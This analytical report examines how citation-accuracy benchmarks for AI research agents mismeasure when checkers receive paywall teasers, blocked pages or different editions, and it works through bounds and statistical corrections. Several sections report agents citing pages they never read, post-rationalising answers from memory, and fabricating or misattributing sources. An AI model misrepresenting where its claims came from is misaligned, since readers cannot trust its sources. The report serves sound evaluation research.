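The agent never visits the newspaper's site. Its search tool returns an extract from a stored copy of the full article, and the extract includes this paragraph. The agent writes that bus ridership in the city rose by 12% in 2024 and links to the article, so its citation is correct.

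A week later, the checker's program requests the same address. It has no subscriber's cookie, so the server replies with the code 200 and this text:

> City's buses fill up again
>
> More people are riding the city's buses than at any time since the pandemic, the transport authority announced on Tuesday.
>
> At Central Station, drivers describe packed morning services on routes that ran half empty two years ago.
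>
> Subscribe to keep reading.

This teaser is about 280 characters long, so it would easily pass the CiteTrace crawler's 50-character test. An ordinary subscription offer probably wouldn't match the crawler's patterns for bot blocking either.

The judge then compares the teaser with the claim. The teaser reports that more people are using buses in the right city, but it gives no percentage, number of journeys or figure for 2024. The claim depends on a specific number, so the judge correctly concludes that the teaser doesn't support it.

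| Evaluation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| FACT | "Not support" |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | 1 for a working link, 1 for relevance, 0 for factual accuracy |
| Seo and colleagues | "Misattributed" or "fabricated", which both count as failures |

A stronger judge wouldn't help, because it would read the same four lines. A person with a subscription would find the sentence in about a minute.

### Missing text and missing support

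The rubrics that judges follow make this mistake likely. *Cited but Not Verified* gives a 0 for factual accuracy when the facts are "contradicted, absent, or uncertain", but each of these findings requires different evidence. If the visible part of the article puts the rise at 3%, the judge has some reason to doubt the claim even without the rest. A missing figure is evidence against the agent only if the judge has the whole article. "Uncertain" may be the best answer a judge can give about a teaser, but it gets the same 0 as a contradiction.

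Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale. "Fabricated" (1) means that the source supports none of the claim, and "misattributed" (2) means that it offers only tangential evidence. Both count as failures. "Contradicted" (3) covers claims that reverse the source or drop its hedging, and does not count as a failure. The researchers draw the line there because a reader who opens the source can find a contradicted claim in some form, but can't verify a misattributed or fabricated one. That is reasonable if the judge has the complete page. But if the judge has only a teaser, an agent that accurately reports paragraph nine fails, while an agent that reverses a finding in paragraph one may pass.

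Comparing the judge with human annotators may not reveal the problem either. On 200 samples, Seo and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.858 between their judge and the majority of three annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the annotators worked from the crawler's text, they would have seen the same teaser as the judge and agreed with it. To catch these errors, an evaluator needs annotators who open the cited pages themselves, with subscriptions where necessary.

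Checkers also cut long pages short. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the relevance judge receives the first 5,000 characters of a page, which covers most news articles but only the opening of a long government report. The paper doesn't mention a limit for the factual accuracy judge, but if the same limit applied, any fact further down the page would score 1 for relevance and 0 for accuracy.

The published scores fit this pattern. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of pairs passed on relevance but only 47.7% on factual accuracy. In a further experiment, when the researchers raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual accuracy fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute this to information overload, and they may well be right. But an agent that searches for longer may also pick up facts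 from deeper in longer documents that a shortened copy would leave out. Running the judge again on complete pages would show how much of the fall remains.

In CiteTrace, the judge called 24.5% of the citations fabricated, and few fell between full support and fabrication. Seo and colleagues suggest that models mostly either use a source or ignore it. A crawler that sometimes gets the relevant passage and sometimes doesn't would produce the same split.

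Many of the failures seem to be real, though. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro share a search system and cite similar types of source, so missing text should affect them about equally. But the judge failed 34.1% of Sonar's citations and 18.0% of Sonar Reasoning Pro's. Most of that gap probably comes from how the models used their sources.

The failure rates for the two Claude models, 12.3% and 13.1%, may be a rough measure of the access problem itself. Seo and colleagues report that they took the text from a field called `cited_text` in Anthropic's replies. Anthropic's documentation describes this field as a short extract from the source, not a sentence from the answer. If the researchers used it unchanged, the judge was checking whether each page contained words that the agent's tool had already copied from it. The failure rates would then show how often the crawler's copy lacked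 text that the agent's copy had, plus any mistakes by the judge. However, the paper describes the extracted text as part of the answer, so `cited_text` could just be a confusing label. Comparing a few dozen pairs with the models' original answers would show which text the judge received.

### Do teasers explain the news figure?

The CiteTrace crawler failed least often on news sites, perhaps partly because teasers passed as articles. But it may also have received many complete articles, for example from sites with overlay paywalls.

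A researcher could test this by fetching a sample of the news addresses twice, once with a similar crawler and once in a subscriber's browser, and comparing the lengths of the text. Many publishers also label paywalled articles for search engines by setting `isAccessibleForFree` to false in the page's JSON-LD. If teasers cause citations to fail, a model's citations should fail more often on pages with this label than on free pages from the same newspaper. The test would need new fetches because the public dataset omits the page text, and some sites will have changed their rules since April 2026.

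Even if every news page was a teaser, teasers could explain only a small part of CiteTrace's fidelity failures, because just 5,736 of the addresses the crawler read, about 2%, were news sites. That count may be low, since the much larger "commercial and other" group could include smaller newspapers and magazines. Still, journal abstracts are probably a bigger problem. The crawler read 33,168 academic addresses, or 12% of the total. Many of these papers are free, but for a subscription journal the crawler would typically get an abstract, which easily passes the 50-character test but often lacks the specific result that a report cites.

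### Another country's price

A different edition can be worse for the agent than a missing passage, because the page then appears to contradict the agent's claim. If the agent reports a laptop's price in dollars and the checker's copy gives it in euros, a careful judge may notice the different currency, but it would have no way to notice a price test like Instacart's.

Price differences between countries can affect only some citations. Seo and colleagues found that company pages made up about 21% of the sources for every model, and most claims that cite them probably aren't about prices. But in a benchmark on shopping or software costs, an evaluator who sees a different price should fetch the page again from the agent's country before treating the difference as a possible error.

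### The Haus Research audit

A widely reported audit of Perplexity, published by Haus Research on 2 September 2026, combined unreadable pages and missing figures in one headline number. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Haus Research asked Sonar and Sonar Pro, the Perplexity models available to developers, 310 factual questions about 210 technology companies. The questions covered topics such as founding dates, funding, staff numbers and the price of the cheapest plan.

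The auditors ran a program on the 1,826 citations attached to sentences containing numbers. It searched each cited page for the sentence's numbers and passed the citation if it found at least one, treating "$185 million" and "$185M" as the same. Even so, 34.7% of the citations failed, because the page either wouldn't open or contained none of the numbers.

News accounts disagree about how the failures divide. In TechFeed, 16.1% is the share of readable pages that lacked the numbers. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Perplexity erra um terço das fontes que cita como prova, diz estudo* (2026) gives 16.1% as the share of citations behind a login, a paywall or bot blocking. Two other figures in Exame allow a rough separation for Sonar. It reports that 78.7% of citations were accessible, and that 65.9% of Sonar's citations for numbers passed. If both percentages describe the same citations, the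 results are:

| Outcome for Sonar | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Page opened and contained a cited number | 65.9% |
| Page opened without any cited number | 12.8% |
| Page did not open | 21.3% |

By this estimate, about five in eight failures came from pages the auditors couldn't read. Among pages that opened, 16.3% lacked the numbers, which is less than half the headline rate and close to TechFeed's 16.1%. The estimate is uncertain because the 78.7% may cover all of Sonar's citations, including those for sentences without numbers.

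Dead links were rare, at 1.3%. Far more of the unread pages were on sites such as PitchBook, ZoomInfo, Crunchbase and Reuters. Several of these companies sell the kind of data needed to answer the questions, including funding totals and staff numbers. The auditors acknowledged that a subscriber might find the cited figure there.

The pages that opened without the figure probably include both correct and incorrect citations. For example, Sonar answered that the first paid plan from Vercel, a website hosting company, starts at $20 a month, and cited Vercel's plans page. The page listed the plans, but the auditors found no "$20". They had downloaded the HTML without running any scripts, so a reader's browser may have shown the price, or Sonar may have read it on a different page.

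Other failures look like real mistakes. Both models gave companies' full street addresses and cited Wikipedia. The auditors checked four of the articles, including those on Docker and Substack, and found none of the addresses. Access can't easily explain this, because Wikipedia is free and its article text is in the HTML. Some answers mentioned that several business directories list the address, so Sonar probably found it in a directory and cited the wrong page.

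The failure rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts citations or claims. Many sentences had several citations, and when the auditors required only one of the cited pages to contain the claim's number, 14.4% of 872 claims failed. If a report cites both Crunchbase and an open news article for the same funding total, a reader can still check the total in the article.

It isn't clear who carried out the audit. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that its website was a day old and had the same layout as the site of Trellner, another group that published a critical report on Perplexity that day. One commenter couldn't find the group's named leaders on LinkedIn. Nobody has confirmed these suspicions, and the auditors released their questions, cited addresses and verdicts, so others can repeat the work. Until someone does, the 34.7% is weak evidence about Perplexity.

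### Is a page the reader can't open a bad source?

Some people would say these scores aren't too low. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), from the blog The AI Downside, argues that a citation is "a promise that someone can retrace your steps". By that standard, a link to a locked page breaks the promise even if the answer is correct. This is a fair complaint for a reader without a subscription. In the Haus audit, 84.2% of Sonar's answers included at least one address that the auditors couldn't open. Readers often couldn't turn to a saved copy either, because the Wayback Machine had never saved about a quarter of the cited pages that the auditors looked up.

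Wikipedia takes the opposite position. Under its verifiability policy, editors should not reject a reliable source because it is difficult or expensive to access, so they can cite a paywalled article or a printed book that only a few libraries hold. Somebody has to be able to check the source, even if most readers can't.

That rule works partly because Wikipedia's editors can mark a link as requiring a subscription, ask volunteers to look up a source, and ask whoever added a citation for the relevant quotation. The reader of an agent's report usually has only the link. Wikipedia also asks editors to cite the place where they read something, which an agent doesn't do when it reads a republished copy and cites the original newspaper.

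An evaluator can account for both views by scoring access separately from support. *Cited but Not Verified* partly does this, since its link score is meant to catch paywalled pages as well as dead ones. A low link score means readers will have trouble checking the report. The problem is that the same paywall can also produce a 0 for factual accuracy, which implies that the agent misreported the article.

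Treating every locked page as unsupported would also give developers an incentive to build agents that replace a subscription journal with a free blog repeating the same number, since the swap could raise an agent's score. Blogs and social media already made up 29.2% of the citations that Seo and colleagues evaluated, compared with 8.8% for research papers. They also describe a model that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at the address of a site that had closed months earlier. They would have given the source their top score for suitability, and they blame the failure on the closed site rather than the model's choice.

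It is still reasonable to expect an agent to cite a freely accessible source when an equally good one exists. In the bus example, the transport authority may publish the same figures on its own website, and linking to them would be more useful to most readers. An evaluator could mark the agent down for citing the newspaper instead, but should not record the 12% as unsupported.

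## When does the mismatch make citations look better than they are?

Differences in access can also raise an agent's score. If neither the agent nor the checker could open a page, an evaluator who drops unreadable pages may exclude a claim that the agent took from a search extract or from memory. If only the checker could open the page, a lucky guess by the agent can pass as a sourced claim. A judge that receives too little text may also approve a claim because the claim fits its existing assumptions. These errors probably get less attention than citations wrongly marked as failures, since developers have little reason to dispute verdicts in their favour.

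### Weak citations that drop out of the count

Suppose a report has 20 citations, each to a different page. The agent opened 12 of the pages and reported them accurately. The sites hosting the other eight blocked its tools, so it relied on a line or two from the search results and got four of those claims wrong. The same sites then block the checker. An evaluator who excludes the eight pages reports an accuracy of 100%, but a person who could open every page would find that 16 of the 20 support their claims, or 80%.

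This problem is worst with barriers that stop most programs, such as logins and bot challenges. It matters less when a site blocks only programs it can't identify, because an agent from a large company may still have read the page.

The closed climate site in CiteTrace may be an example. GPT-5 cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment for the claim that warming would make winters in northern New England more comfortable and lengthen the frost-free season. The site had closed in June 2025, about nine months before Seo and colleagues collected the answer, so GPT-5's search tool can't have fetched the live page. The address included OpenAI's tracking code, which suggests that it came from a search index, although the researchers also write that the model generated it from training data. The crawler couldn't read the page either, so the results left out this claim and its citation. The published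 failure rate would therefore be the same whether GPT-5 summarised a stored copy correctly or made up the details.

### A guess that the full article confirms

Suppose the agent requests the newspaper's article on bus ridership and gets only the teaser. The teaser reports that more people are riding the buses than at any time since the pandemic, and that drivers describe packed morning services. The agent's search results contain nothing more from the article. The agent writes four claims and cites the article for each. A checker with a subscription then reads the whole article.

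| Claim in the report | Agent's copy (teaser) | Checker's copy (full article) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridership is at its highest since the pandemic | Has this | Has this | Supported |
| Ridership rose by 12% in 2024 | No figure | Up 12% | Supported |
| The transport authority credits commuters returning to offices | No reason given | Gives this reason | Supported |
| The authority will add services next year | No plans mentioned | No money for new services | Not supported |

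Citation accuracy is 75%, but only one claim in four is supported by text the agent received. The agent may have remembered the 12% from its training, and it could have guessed the reason from the packed morning services. The checker's verdicts are all correct about the article, but the 75% doesn't measure how well the agent used its source.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives some idea of how often a model can be right without a source. In its experiment, two models answered questions from a public dataset. With no supporting text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.6% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6%. With the full supporting text, both answered more than 92% correctly. A city's bus figures are surely harder to guess than the answers to these questions, but research reports also contain many well-known facts.

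A checker can see more than the agent did even without a subscription. If the agent's tool didn't run the script that loads a page's ridership table, a checker with a full browser could confirm a figure that the agent had guessed. An evaluator who gives the checker a better browser will therefore accept some correct citations that were wrongly rejected before, but will also credit some guesses. The rise in the score won't show how much came from each.

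The checker may also get a different version of the page that happens to match the claim. An agent might read in a review that a laptop costs $999 and cite the manufacturer's shop, whose German page showed the agent a price of €1,149. A checker in the United States opens the same link, finds $999 and passes the citation. In a price test like Instacart's, with five equally common prices for a dozen eggs, an agent that saw $3.99 but mistakenly wrote $4.59, another of the five prices, would pass a fifth of the time.

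Loose matching rules, like the one in the Haus Research audit, make such accidents more likely. If one matching number is enough, a claim that a company raised $50 million in 2021 could pass because "2021" appears elsewhere on the page.

### When the judge fills in missing text

An LLM judge that receives an empty page or a login form may still return a verdict of "supported", even though the page contains no evidence for the claim. The claim may match something in the judge's training data, or the page's title and address may hint at it. For example, an address that ends in "bus-ridership-up-12-percent" contains most of the claim. Seo and colleagues gave their judge only the cited sentence and the page's text, which at least rules out hints from the address.

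Several experiments have measured what judges do when they don't have the right text. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used 300 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. In one condition, they removed the evidence for each claim and left only passages written for other claims. The judges usually answered "not enough information", but one with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers' conclusions. The models may have already known the answers, and some of the remaining passages may also have been relevant.

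These verdicts persisted even when the researchers required models to quote a passage, used a program to check that the quotation was genuine, and had another model decide what it showed. A passage about a prank website called React 365 led this procedure to reject the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The passage and the claim had only the number in common. That error counts against the claim, but a chance match could just as easily support one.

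These were small models that were allowed to leave a claim undecided, while the FACT judge has to choose between "support" and "not support". The 43 and 21 therefore don't translate directly into an error rate for citation checks.

Kumar and colleagues compared the same judges with and without the source passages. In one case, an AI system answered that its passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The judge found no error in this answer in three attempts without the passages, but when given them, it reported that one included a price range per square foot.

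They also tested three judges on a larger collection of claims that people had already compared with source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the best judge without the source still did much worse than the weakest judge with it, so paying for a better judge is a poor substitute for getting the page.

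Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge approves or rejects too much. Wrong text seems to cause unfair rejections. When the judge got a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge with bad text will favour the agent.

The same caution applies to *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. When the experiment replaced the reference with a wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Detailed instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the judge would have given on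 its own.

This shows that judges sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead of the text they are given. But half of the candidate answers matched the new reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell most on the answers that did match. The judges seem mainly to have rejected statements that contradicted what they had learned, which in a citation check would penalise an agent for accurately reporting a surprising page. The experiment is weaker evidence for the opposite error, which inflates scores by approving a familiar fact that the page doesn't contain. Newer models may also be less affected, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points in the results for randomly chosen or plausible wrong answers.

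Judges can also treat missing information as a sign that a citation is sound. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if cited documents were still in force. The judges had the documents' texts and a record of which documents had been replaced. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention the gap. Warning the judges that the record was unchecked or incomplete restored most of the lost performance for three of the four. An evaluator could similarly try telling the judge when a page looks like a teaser.

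The judge's instructions also affect how it treats missing text. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks medical claims against quotations from clinical guidelines. Its judge may use only the quotation and must choose the less favourable verdict when in doubt. This should reduce undeserved credit, but it also makes an agent that cited a page correctly more likely to lose credit when the judge's copy is incomplete. The legal research system in *L-MARS* (2025) has a separate label for sources that are unreachable, invented or absent from the text it retrieved. Its judge may not accept a citation with an invented address, even if a different source supports the claim.

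*DeepResearchEval* allows evidence from sources other than the cited page because it measures whether statements are true. It found that 82.3% of statements by the agent Manus were right, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the agent's links supported them.

Access scores can also be too high. The benchmark in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) counts a link as accessible if the server returns a 200 status code. No person or language model reviews that result, so a login screen sent with a 200 would pass.

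An evaluator can measure undeserved approvals by giving the judge some real claims paired with an empty page, a login screen or an unrelated article. If the judge marks 6 of 200 such pairs as supported, it approves about 3% of claims whose pages contain no evidence for them. True, well-known claims make the best test because the judge is most likely to recognise them.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

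In the bus example, the citation for the claim about commuters is correct because the article supports the claim, but the agent didn't learn it from the article. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions.

1. The document is among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
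3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The researchers give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and cite a document only because it contains the same answer, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation look exactly the same as those of a model that used the document.

A checker that opens links tests only whether the page supports the claim, using its own copy of the page. A record of the agent's searches, like those behind the figures in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing*, can help show whether the agent received the page. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether the agent drew the claim from the page, since an agent can receive a page and still write from memory.

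Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase appeared in the new answer in 63–70% of cases. The table shows how often the model then cited the altered passage for it.

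| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

A loose phrase at the end of a passage is little evidence for anything, so the model seems to have matched words in many of these cases. Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because the 57% applies to passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not to the model's ordinary citations. Some of the altered passages may also have supported the answer, since they were already about the right subject. The experiment covered only one model from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current research agents.

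A more direct test follows from the third condition. An evaluator who controls the agent's tools could change "up 12%" to "up 17%" in the text the tools return. If the agent's report still gives 12%, the figure came from somewhere else.

Some readers only need to open the article and find the sentence, and won't care how the agent arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who uses the score to predict how an agent will do on other subjects. An agent that guesses well about familiar topics will probably fail on recent or surprising facts, where readers depend most on its sources.

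### Are CiteTrace's failure rates lower bounds?

Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because the crawler failed most often on forums and blogs, which they consider poor sources. The main rates are 27.1% for citations of unsuitable sources and 30.6% for unfaithful citations, which the judge called fabricated or misattributed. (This is a different use of "unfaithful" from Wallat's, since it compares only the claim and the page.)

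The researchers' scoring rules make the argument plausible for unsuitable sources, at least on some topics. Each source gets a score from 1 to 5 based on its type and topic, and 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable.

| Topic | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal | 1 | 1 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 |
| Education, science, technical | 3 | 2 |
| Code and data | 5 | 2 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 4 |

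On medical, legal and financial topics, every failed forum or blog page would have counted as unsuitable. The researchers estimate that including the failed pages would raise the rate of unsuitable citations on these topics by 7 to 9 percentage points. They add this increase to the 27.1% rate for all topics, but the rate for these three was already 38.3%, so the estimate implies about 45% to 47%.

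The argument is weaker for the other topics, which make up about 65% of the evaluated citations. The researchers count forums as acceptable sources for these topics, so recovering a lost programming forum would lower the unsuitable rate. The crawler lost about three times as many addresses from forums as from blogs and social networks.

None of this shows that the rate of unfaithful citations is a lower bound. For that, the claims citing lost pages would have to be unfaithful more often than the rest, and a forum's low suitability score is no evidence of this. The published results point slightly the other way. The researchers give the share of citations that failed on only one of their three measures (the third compares a source's purpose with the user's question) and the share that failed on all three. From these figures, about 6.6% of all citations were both unsuitable and unfaithful.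 That gives

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{unsuitable}) \approx \frac{6.6}{27.1} \approx 24\%$$

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{suitable}) \approx \frac{30.6 - 6.6}{100 - 27.1} \approx 33\%$$

The models were therefore unfaithful less often when they cited unsuitable sources. If the forums and blogs that the crawler couldn't read resembled the unsuitable sources it could read, including them would have lowered the unfaithful rate. But differences between models may explain this pattern. Claude's citations often went to blogs and had low unfaithful rates, while GPT-5 cited many official sources and had a high unfaithful rate. The pattern could disappear within a single model's citations. Researchers could check this with the labels in the public dataset.

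A better argument for a lower bound, which the researchers don't make, is that the overall unfaithful rate gives Claude too much weight. The crawler read most of the pages that Claude cited but lost many more of those cited by Gemini and xAI's models, which had higher unfaithful rates. If each model's lost citations were unfaithful as often as its readable ones, the overall rate would be 32.1% instead of 30.6%. This corrects only for the mix of models and still assumes that each model's lost pages are like its readable ones.

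Seo and colleagues also suggest that counting links their crawler never reached would worsen Google's results, but it would do so only by assuming that those citations were bad. Claims citing the missed pages could be unfaithful more often if the sites also blocked the models' search tools and left them with short extracts. The tools may equally have had full stored copies of the forum threads. The researchers could check by opening a random sample of the missed pages in an ordinary browser and judging those citations in the same way.

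## How large can the error be, and can it change which system ranks first?

Three numbers determine how far unreadable pages distort a citation score. Let *a* be the readable share, the fraction of citation pairs for which the checker obtained usable text. Let *s* be the share of readable pairs whose page supports the claim, and *u* the same share among unreadable pairs, which the evaluator doesn't know. The true citation accuracy is

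$$\theta = as + (1-a)u$$

An evaluator who drops the unreadable pairs reports *s*. The error is

$$s - \theta = s - as - (1-a)u = (1-a)(s-u)$$

An evaluator who counts them as failures reports *as*, and the error is

$$as - \theta = -(1-a)u$$

If the checker reads every page, both errors are zero. Otherwise, dropping the pairs with unreadable pages makes the score too high or too low unless those pages support their claims exactly as often as the readable ones. Counting those pairs as failures makes the score too low if any of the unreadable pages supports its claim, but never makes it too high.

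Two of the invented examples from earlier sections show the difference. Each is a report with 20 citations and a true accuracy of 80%. In report A, the claims citing pages the checker couldn't read are as accurate as the rest. In report B, the sites that block the checker had also blocked the agent, and the agent got half of the claims citing those sites wrong.

| Report | *a* | *s* | *u* | Score if dropped | Score if counted as failures |
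|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 60% |

Dropping unreadable pages gives the smaller error whenever *u* is more than half of *s*, whatever the readable share. In report B, *u* is exactly half of *s*, so the two errors are the same size. If unreadable pages are mostly ordinary articles behind paywalls and bot blocking, *u* is probably well above half of *s*, so dropping them is the better choice.

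These formulas treat all pairs as one pool. For FACT, which averages over tasks, they apply to each report separately.

### The worst case

The evaluator knows *a* and *s*, and *u* must be between 0 and 1, so the true accuracy is between *as* and *as* + (1 − *a*). The width of this range equals the share of pairs the checker can't read. If the checker reads 95% of pairs, the range is 5 percentage points wide.

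The same reasoning applies to failure rates. In CiteTrace, Seo and colleagues judged 761,495 of 1,271,046 pairs, or 59.9%, and found 30.6% of those unfaithful, which is 18.3% of all pairs (0.599 × 0.306). Most of the other pairs cited pages that the crawler couldn't read, though filters for code, tables and defective sentences removed about 3% of the total. The unjudged 40.1% could all be faithful or all be unfaithful, so the true rate is between 18.3% and 58.4%.

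Even this range assumes that the judge's verdicts are right.

The ranges for individual models, calculated from the published counts, vary a lot in width.

| Model | Pairs judged | Published unfaithful rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.0% | 12.3% | 9.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 78.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 36.1% |
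| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.2% | 30.0% | 12.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 33.1% | 13.6% | 72.4% |
| Sonar | 68.9% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 49.2% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.3% | 42.3% | 29.3% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 53.4% | 42.6% | 22.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 60.5% |

Ten models allow 45 comparisons between two models. In only one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 against GPT-5 mini, do the ranges not overlap.

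Worst-case ranges are usually too pessimistic, because they allow for one model's unjudged pairs all being faithful while another's are all unfaithful. A more useful test is how much the unjudged pairs would have to differ from the judged ones to reverse a particular result. For Gemini 3 Flash to match Claude Sonnet's unfaithful rate of 13.1%, only 1.2% of its unjudged pairs could be unfaithful, compared with 30.0% of its judged pairs. That difference is hard to believe, so unread pages almost certainly don't explain Claude's lead over Gemini, though it is separately uncertain which text the judge received for Claude.

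Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Sonar is much less secure. If Sonar's unjudged pairs resemble its judged ones, Gemini would fall behind once 34.8% of its unjudged pairs are unfaithful. That is only 1.7 percentage points above the rate among its judged pairs.

### Narrowing the range

An evaluator can narrow the range without opening more pages by reweighting the results by site type. Suppose a set of reports has 100 citation pairs, 60 to news articles and 40 to forum threads.

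| Type of site | Pairs | Read | Supported | Supported share of those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 60 | 48 | 36 | 75% |
| Forums | 40 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 42 | 70% |

Dropping the unread pairs gives 70%, but news makes up 80% of the pages read and only 60% of those cited. Weighting news and other pages by their shares of the citations gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50%, or 65%. The worst-case range is 42% to 82%.

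Reweighting assumes that unread pages are like the read ones within each type, which is a weaker assumption than that they are alike overall. Even this can fail, because a huge forum that blocks programs may be cited for different claims than a small one that lets them in, and a newspaper's locked investigations may differ from its free news briefs. Finer groups help, but a publisher that refuses every request leaves no readable pages to estimate from. The evaluator then has to use the rate from similar sites or keep the full range for that publisher.

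Checking a random sample of the unread pairs by hand is more reliable. If people check *n* of them and find that a share *û* are supported, the estimate and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$\hat\theta = as + (1-a)\hat u \qquad \pm\ 1.96\,(1-a)\sqrt{\frac{\hat u(1-\hat u)}{n}}$$

The sample is used only to estimate the result for the unjudged pairs, so its sampling error is multiplied by 1 − *a* in the overall estimate. For CiteTrace, randomly sampling 400 of the 509,551 unjudged pairs would give a margin of at most 2 points and narrow the range from 40 points to less than 4. At five minutes a pair, this would take about 33 hours, which is little work for a dataset of this size.

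The sample must be random, because sampling only pages that are easy to open would repeat the original problem. People will also fail to open some pages. If they can't read a fifth of the sample, those pages remain fully uncertain and add about 8 points to CiteTrace's range.

An evaluator could model the sampling on the audit of "unknown" links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, but would need people with subscriptions instead of the headless browser used there. The browser reached real content on 54.5% of GPT-5.1's links, 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 19.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. An evaluator who wants to compare agents should therefore sample each agent's unread pages separately, because a single combined estimate would hide such differences.

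### Correcting the verdicts on partial pages

When the judge gets a teaser and the evaluator doesn't notice, the evaluator can still correct the total by estimating how often the judge is wrong. The formulas for unreadable pairs don't help in this case.

The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the judge answers "support" when the full page supports the claim. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that it answers "not support" when the full page doesn't. The judge accepts some correct citations and some incorrect ones, so the share it accepts is

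$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing, which means *J* must be above 0.

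Correcting for the *DeepResearch Bench* judge's agreement rates of 96% and 92% raises Perplexity's citation accuracy from 90.2% to (0.902 − 0.08) / 0.88, or 93.4%, and OpenAI's from 78.0% to 79.5%. These changes are small, but they may correct only for the judge's misreading. If the annotators read the same fetched text as the judge, they would also have missed any passages absent from it.

Suppose that 80% of an agent's citations are correct and a quarter of the cited pages reach the judge as teasers. On complete pages, the judge accepts 96% of correct citations. On teasers, it accepts only 24%, because the supporting passage is usually missing. It accepts 5% of incorrect citations on both kinds of page.

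| Pages | *q*<sub>1</sub> | *q*<sub>0</sub> | *J* | Judge accepts | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 77.8% | 80% |
| Teasers | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 20.2% | 80% |
| All | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 63.4% | 80% |

An evaluator who measures the error rates on a realistic mixture of pages gets the right answer from the last row. If the error rates are measured on complete pages instead, the corrected score is (0.634 − 0.05) / 0.91, or 64.2%, which is still almost 16 points too low.

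Lee and colleagues' method stays valid when the hand-labelled data and the test data contain different shares of correct answers, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore measure those rates on a set with far more bad citations than a normal report has, but not on a set with far fewer teasers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining the results. Complete pages and teasers could be two such groups.

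Even then, the correction for teasers would be fragile, because dividing by a *J* of 0.19 turns each percentage point of error in the judge's acceptance rate into more than 5 points of error in the corrected score. On a blank page, *J* is 0, so the formula is undefined and the evaluator has to fall back on the worst-case range.

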